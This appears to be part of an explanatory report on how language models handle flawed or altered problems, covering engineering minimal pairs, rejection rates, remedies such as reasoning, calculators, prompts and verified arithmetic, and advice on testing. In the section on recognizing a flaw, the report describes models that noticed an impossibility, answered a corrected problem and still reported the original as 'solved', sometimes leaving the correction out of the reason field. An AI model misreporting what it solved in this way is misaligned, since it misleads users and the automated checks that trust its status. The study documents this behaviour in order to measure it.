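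Two independent solving methods had to agree on every numerical answer to within one part in a million. An outside engineering program also confirmed the flaws in three of the five types of problem. The models worked without tools and had to end each reply with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it withheld a required answer.

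In one pair, a 7.8-meter beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Loads of 130 and 510 kilonewtons press on it 3.7 and 6.2 meters from its left end. The heavier load is far enough to the right to lift the left end 3.49 mm off the bed. A gauge at that end shows this rise in the valid version, but in the flawed version it shows a 2.84 mm drop, which is impossible under these loads.

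A rough check is enough to raise suspicion. If the beam were perfectly rigid, one end would lift whenever the combined load acted more than a sixth of the beam's length from the middle. A sixth of this beam's length is 1.3 meters, and the combined load acts about 5.7 meters from the left end, or 1.8 meters from the middle. A real beam bends, so finding the exact rise takes more calculation.

Four models responded differently to the flawed version. GPT-6 Astra calculated that the end should rise by about 3.49 mm, pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the problem, but it ignored the gauge, gave the answers for a beam with a raised end and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact". Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and based its calculation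 on it.

### Recognizing a flaw without rejecting the problem

Fable 5.1's reply was a typical error for newer models. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of their 90 replies, although all 12 stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". The remaining reply, from Opus 5, gave a number that fits no possible state of the beam.

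The three models missed eight of their 18 chances to reject a beam problem with a contradictory gauge, but only four of 72 chances to reject the other types of problem. Ignoring the gauge is a reasonable repair, since engineers also discard faulty readings, and anyone who read Fable 5.1's whole reply would learn what it had done. Its error was to report that it had solved the problem as given. GLM-5.1 made a similar error when it mentioned an obstacle to an everyday request and then gave a plan anyway, although most of the engineering replies changed the problem to one that could be solved.

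Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, so the 12 misses don't represent all leading models. With only 30 problems, though, a model's true miss rate could still be up to about 10%. Older models did much worse, even on problems they could otherwise solve. The table gives first-run results for four Claude models.

| Model | Valid versions solved (of 30) | Flawed versions rejected (of 30) | Flawed versions rejected when it solved the valid one |
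|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 22 of 29 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 5 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 1 of 16 |

Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the valid problems but rejected only five of their flawed counterparts, so a lack of skill in mechanics can't explain most of its misses. It stated the flaw in eight of its 23 misses, but in five of those it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. Sonnet 5 more often made the relevant check but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Yang and Wang chose the types of problem partly because Sonnet 5 failed on them, so its scores are probably lower than they would be on other problems.

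A model can also reject a flawed problem without recognizing the flaw. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard by hand. Its selectivity was therefore slightly below zero.

The researchers also used 20 pairs of simpler problems, each on a single topic. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 missed 23 of the 60 flawed versions, a much higher rate than on the harder set, and stated the flaw in only 11 of those replies. The simpler set contains different kinds of flaw, such as missing data, so the higher rate doesn't show that models are less careful with standard problems. But the 12 misses on the harder set understate how often these models fail to recognize a flaw.

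AI models, not engineers, classified what each reply had recognized, though numerical checks supported the finding that 11 replies had answered a corrected problem. The rejection counts don't depend on these classifications.

### A different result a day later

When Yang and Wang repeated the test, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 27 of the 30 flawed problems, about as many as before. Opus 5 rejected only 12, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs, although it still solved 28 of the valid problems. The prompts and the model's reported name were the same. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind that name or whether its results vary more than the first three runs had shown. In either case, a company that had already tested Opus 5 could have had far more undetected errors soon afterward.

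The available status labels also made a large difference. In the same round of tests, four Claude models received a second version of the prompt, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. It did not tell the models to look for flaws. Rejections rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 and from nine to 30 for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, which had completed only part of the test, went from none to 15 out of 16.

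Some of the earlier misses may therefore have occurred because no suitable label was available. If a model finds an inconsistent reading but can work around it, "cannot solve" may not be an accurate label. But Opus 4.8 had not stated most of the flaws it missed in the first round, so the new label probably also led it to check more carefully.

However, with the new labels, Opus 4.8 solved 19 valid problems, down from 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29. The number of pairs in which a model both solved the valid version and rejected the flawed one rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 and from 8 to 19 for Opus 4.8, but fell from 26 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

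### Why the same error rate matters more here

An overall error rate counts mistakes on routine and unusual cases equally, although mistakes on unusual cases often do the most damage. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients have a feature that makes the usual treatment dangerous. One model treats the other 990 correctly but misses the feature in five of the 10. Another also makes five mistakes, but they are spread evenly over all 1,000 patients. Both models are 99.5% accurate. If a mistake on an unusual patient does 100 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one, the first model does about 50 times as much harm as the second. The first model would still get a perfect score on a test made up only of typical cases.

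These mistakes are also hard to catch by sampling. Suppose an engineering firm sends a model 10,000 problems, of which 100 are impossible, and the model marks 13% of the impossible ones as solved, about the rate for the three recent models on the harder set. Even if the model makes no other errors, the firm accepts 13 impossible designs along with 9,900 valid ones. An engineer who checked 100 accepted designs at random would have about a one-in-eight chance of finding any of the 13. The flawed answers would have the same layout and number of decimal places as the rest.

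Software can miss an error that a person would notice. In Yang and Wang's study, models returned their final answers in a machine-readable format with fields for a status and a reason. Of the 11 replies that answered a corrected version of the problem, six mentioned the correction in the reason field and five mentioned it only in the surrounding text. A program that read only the status would have accepted all 11 as solutions to the original problem, and one that also read the reason would still have missed the correction in five.

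### Documented harm

None of these studies documents an injury, a failed structure or a financial loss caused by a model that gave a familiar answer to a changed problem. The researchers tested models on written questions, generated mechanics problems or the records of past patients, and nobody acted on the models' answers. The studies also don't measure how often models make such mistakes in tax, legal or financial work.

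The study of South African patients comes closest to estimating the danger. Its jury gave 10% to 18% of each model's responses a low safety rating, meaning that treatment based on them would probably cause major harm or worse. It gave the ward's own diagnoses such a rating in 22% of cases. These figures cover every kind of diagnostic error, so we can't tell from them how many errors came from familiar patterns. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect mistakes by the specialists whose diagnoses served as the standard.

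To trace a real injury to this failure, an investigator would need the full prompt, the exact version of the model, its complete reply and evidence that someone relied on that reply. The investigator would then have to run the case several times with and without the unusual detail, as in a minimal pair, because the same wrong advice could have come from missing knowledge, a misread scan or an outdated rule.

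## Tests of remedies

A model can get a familiar-looking problem wrong because it skips the computation, makes a mistake in it, or solves the wrong problem. The remedies researchers have tested mostly help with skipped or faulty computation, and help much less when the model has misunderstood the problem.

### Written reasoning

Some models can answer with or without extended reasoning, so researchers can test its effect without changing the model. Shojaee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi and their other puzzles. On the smallest puzzles, the model did as well or better without extended reasoning and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, extended reasoning gave a clear advantage that grew with puzzle size. On the largest, the model failed either way, so extended reasoning had only raised the size at which it failed.

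Results on altered problems are less consistent. Reasoning helped Grok 4.1 a great deal on the car wash question but barely changed the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on RoR-Bench's altered problems.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report a larger gain on their altered puzzles, where Gemini scored 58.4% with "thinking" and 48.3% without. But they give the same scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, respectively, so they seem to have compared two models. Pro solved 33 puzzles that Flash missed, and Flash solved 18 that Pro missed.

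A model can also give the familiar answer after a long chain of thought. o1 gave nearly the whole solution to the original puzzle on about a fifth of the trivial puzzles in Unpuzzles. Malek and colleagues left o3 and DeepSeek-R1 out of this analysis because those models often gave only a final answer, but their wrong answers were usually correct for the original puzzles.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. The researchers designed the tasks to find this effect, and the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic, so longer reasoning isn't harmful in general. Writing out steps lets a model do a longer calculation, but the model may still start from the wrong problem.

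### Calculators and code

When a program does the arithmetic, the result is exact, but the model still has to decide to call the program, give it the right calculation and copy the result into its answer. Suppose it calls the program in 98% of the cases where it needs to, sets up 95% of those calculations correctly and copies 99.5% of the results correctly. If any of these failures makes the answer wrong, it will be right about

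0.98 × 0.95 × 0.995 ≈ 93%

of the time, even though the program never makes a mistake.

Two of these failures, skipping the program and miscopying its result, caused the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro still made with code execution in the addition study by Bie and colleagues. The study couldn't test whether the model would set up the right calculation, because every prompt specified which numbers to add.

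Small models often fail to call a calculator when they need one, or call it when they don't. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines this need separately for each model, since one model may be able to do a sum that another can't. Qwen3-4B failed to call a calculator it needed on 14.5% of arithmetic questions, Llama 3.1 8B on 30.1% and Llama 3.2 3B on 39.0%. Qwen3-8B instead made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of the questions. On factual questions with a search tool, it more often failed to make a call it needed, so a model's errors with one tool don't reliably predict its errors with another.

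In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most of the models tested on multiplication called the calculator nearly every time. For four of them, the calculator corrected almost every wrong answer and almost never made a right answer wrong, so the unnecessary calls did little harm to accuracy. A Mistral model didn't call the calculator in most of the cases where it would have helped. A Llama 3.2 model called it almost every time, but the calls corrected none of its wrong answers and turned 166 right answers into wrong ones.

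A model's activations may already contain the information it needs to decide whether to call a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a linear probe that could predict from these activations whether the model needed a tool, although the model's own decisions followed this signal poorly. The paper then used the probe to control the decision. This requires access to the activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

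Mohsenvand measured how well a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, sets up calculations for an exact arithmetic system called Sketchpad. With four examples in its prompt, the model made 80.9% of the calls to Sketchpad that it should have made and wrote the right calculation for 78.9% of word problems. Further training raised these figures to 98.9% and 92.8%. On most of the remaining 7% of word problems, the user would presumably get an exact answer to the wrong calculation.

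The training also lowered accuracy on school word problems, from 54.9% to 49.1% on 1,069 problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development. The trained model called Sketchpad on 619 of these problems and solved 327 of them, while the original model solved 368 of the same 619, so exact arithmetic did not make up for weaker reasoning about what to calculate.

Larger models set up school problems far more reliably, but they can still fail to identify when a task needs a calculation, as they did with the laboratory reports in the previous section. A calculator does not help with the car wash question, because the only number in it is a distraction.

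### Prompts

Jo's first car wash study tested which part of a long prompt led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer correctly. One part had the model describe the situation, task, action and result, following STAR, a format for answering job interview questions. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

| Instructions added to the question | "Drive" answers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role as an expert advisor | 0 |
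| Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 |
| Role, STAR, facts about the user and further background | 20 |

STAR raised accuracy from 0% to 85% (17 of 20 answers), and the fullest prompt reached 100%. Only the increase from 85% to 100% could easily be chance. STAR also helped much more than giving the model facts about the user, even though those facts included everything it needed.

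Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must move, later forward passes can use that text. This explanation is plausible, but a model that was already likely to answer "drive" might also have been more likely to describe the task that way.

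A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), gave the short STAR prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 20 runs of one test and all 100 runs of a second. The study also tested STAR inside a real interview-coaching app's prompt of more than 60 lines. There, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 (30%) with another.

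Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began its reply with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, found that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. A model can't base its first words on reasoning it hasn't written yet, so the order of answer and reasoning matters in a case like this.

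The main results support this explanation only in part. According to Jo's scoring program, none of the 20 replies with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model hadn't just reached the right conclusion too late. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and told the model to play a job candidate, and Jo didn't test these instructions separately. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR either, so we can't tell how much of its perfect score came from the short prompt.

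Both studies used a single question whose answer is "drive", so they can't show whether STAR made the models more selective. Li and colleagues instead tested three prompts on four models, using the minimal pairs in CORE-100. They asked the models either to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources.

Only one of these 12 preregistered comparisons showed a reliable gain. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by 0.041, or about two percentage points of balanced accuracy. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. The goal prompt is similar to the "task" step in STAR, but it seemed to make gpt-oss-120b slightly worse.

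The same researchers had earlier tried the prompt about necessary conditions on 500 questions that were not minimal pairs. The share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly on all ten runs rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the minimal pairs, the same prompt lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.044, because the model more often applied requirements that weren't there.

Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the 500 questions also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions with a hidden requirement, which the prompt was meant to help with. The improvement came from questions where the requirement had been removed, so the overall score alone would give the false impression that the prompt had helped with the original problem.

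Stating the requirement in the question works much better. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised accuracy on questions with a requirement from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from 87% to 98% for gpt-oss-120b. An irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. But a user who knows which clause to add has already done the part of the reasoning that the model missed.

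Telling models what not to do has also produced modest gains. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information, accuracy on the altered puzzles rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best model still solved only 56.4% of them.

### A guarantee for arithmetic

Sketchpad, which Mohsenvand described in October 2026, proves that a model will get the next arithmetic problem right, something even a long run of correct answers can't do. It divides each calculation into steps so small that someone can check every possible step in advance.

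Sketchpad keeps the calculation on a grid. At each step, Qwen3.5-0.8B receives a picture of only three cells and produces an output. Ordinary code writes the output on the grid and selects the next three cells. The model receives no other information about the problem and no record of earlier steps. The model adds 347 and 255 as follows.

| Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
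| blank | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| blank | blank | blank | stop |

After the first step, the code writes the 2 in the answer and puts the 1 in the next column. The final answer is 602. The carry cell can be blank or 1, and each of the two digit cells can be blank or hold any digit, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. A sum of thousand-digit numbers takes more steps but uses the same 242 views. Multiplication, subtraction and the steps needed for division bring the total to 2,446.

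Let f(v) be the model's output for view v, and T(v) the correct output. If f(v) = T(v) for all 2,446 views, every calculation is exact, whatever its length. The proof is by induction. The grid is correct at the start. If it is correct after t steps, the next view is one of the 2,446, so the model's output is correct, and so is the grid after t + 1 steps. Mohsenvand verified the general argument with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

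The model had to learn these steps. Before training, it got 12 of the 2,446 views right. After training, it got all of them right in a 3.5-minute check on the laptop that would run it. It then solved all 220 problems that Mohsenvand had given to the ten language models.

The same network can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, so Mohsenvand also measured the correct output's lead over the next-highest score. The smallest lead was 3.02. If no score changes by as much as 1.51, the correct output must stay ahead, even if its score falls while another rises. But larger changes do happen. When Mohsenvand stored an earlier version's numbers less precisely to save memory, a lead of 9.4 on one view became a deficit of 8.9. The guarantee therefore applies only to the version and hardware that someone has checked.

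### Why the guarantee does not extend to chain of thought

A model that writes a chain of thought takes all its earlier steps as input for each new one, so its possible inputs grow without limit and nobody can check them all. Mohsenvand also proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a network that passes every test and then fails on a longer problem.

The proof starts with a network that gets every individual step right and adds one attention head, which pushes it toward a wrong answer. The strength of the push is

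4Rk / (C + n),

where n is the number of tokens so far, k is how many of them are inputs to the calculation, R is the lead of the correct answer, and C is a constant. The answer becomes wrong when the push is larger than R.

Suppose the longest test has 100 tokens, half of them inputs, and C is 305. At 100 tokens, the push is 200R/405, or about 0.49R, so the network still passes. At 1,000 tokens, it is 2,000R/1,305, or about 1.53R, and the network fails. Testing up to 1,000 tokens would reveal this failure, but another network with a large enough C would still pass.

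This result shows that tests alone can't guarantee correct answers at every length when a model reads its earlier steps. It doesn't show that real reasoning models contain anything like this attention head, or explain their errors. Good test results are still evidence that a model is reliable on similar problems.

Sketchpad also relies on ordinary code to lay out the numbers, choose the cells and control the overall procedure for division. The guarantee assumes that this code is correct and that the pencil-and-paper methods it follows work. It doesn't cover translating a word problem into a calculation, where the trained model often failed.

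For someone who only needs the answer to an arithmetic problem, a calculator is as exact as Sketchpad and much faster. Sketchpad took a median of seven seconds to work out a division to ten decimal places on a laptop. It is more useful for showing that a guarantee requires a finite list of situations with a known correct response to each, and nobody has such a list for river crossings or everyday errands.

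### Testing a model before relying on it

These remedies can make errors less common, but a company that deploys a model still needs to test it on the work the model will do. The evidence supports four steps.

1. Vary the problem. Write several versions of each test question with different numbers, wording and lengths. Models that solved one version of the Alice problem almost every time could fail another that differed only in its numbers. Test the questions inside the full prompt that the product will use, since the STAR instructions that worked perfectly in Jo's short prompt mostly failed in the app's longer one.

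2. Repeat the runs. If a model gives 20 correct answers in a row to the same question, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 100 correct answers, it could still be about 3%. Run the whole set again whenever the prompt or the model changes, and from time to time even if neither seems to have changed. Claude Opus 5 became much worse at rejecting impossible engineering problems in a later run, although the prompts and the model's name had stayed the same.

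3. Include cases where the usual answer is wrong, and pair each with a similar case where the usual answer is right. Score the two kinds separately. In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, models averaged 67.9% over real and altered riddles together, and people averaged 65.8%. These similar averages hid opposite weaknesses, because the models did worse on the altered riddles and the people did worse on the real ones.

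4. Check results independently of the model's reasoning. For an equation, put the proposed solution back into the original. Sketchpad's algebra program makes such checks automatically, and it caught all 200 wrong solutions that Mohsenvand planted in one test. This check can't reveal a missing solution, or show that the equation was the right one for the problem, so a person should also compare the problem the model solved with the one the user asked. Agreement from a second model is weaker evidence, since models from three companies all gave the same wrong answer about the library shelf on every run.
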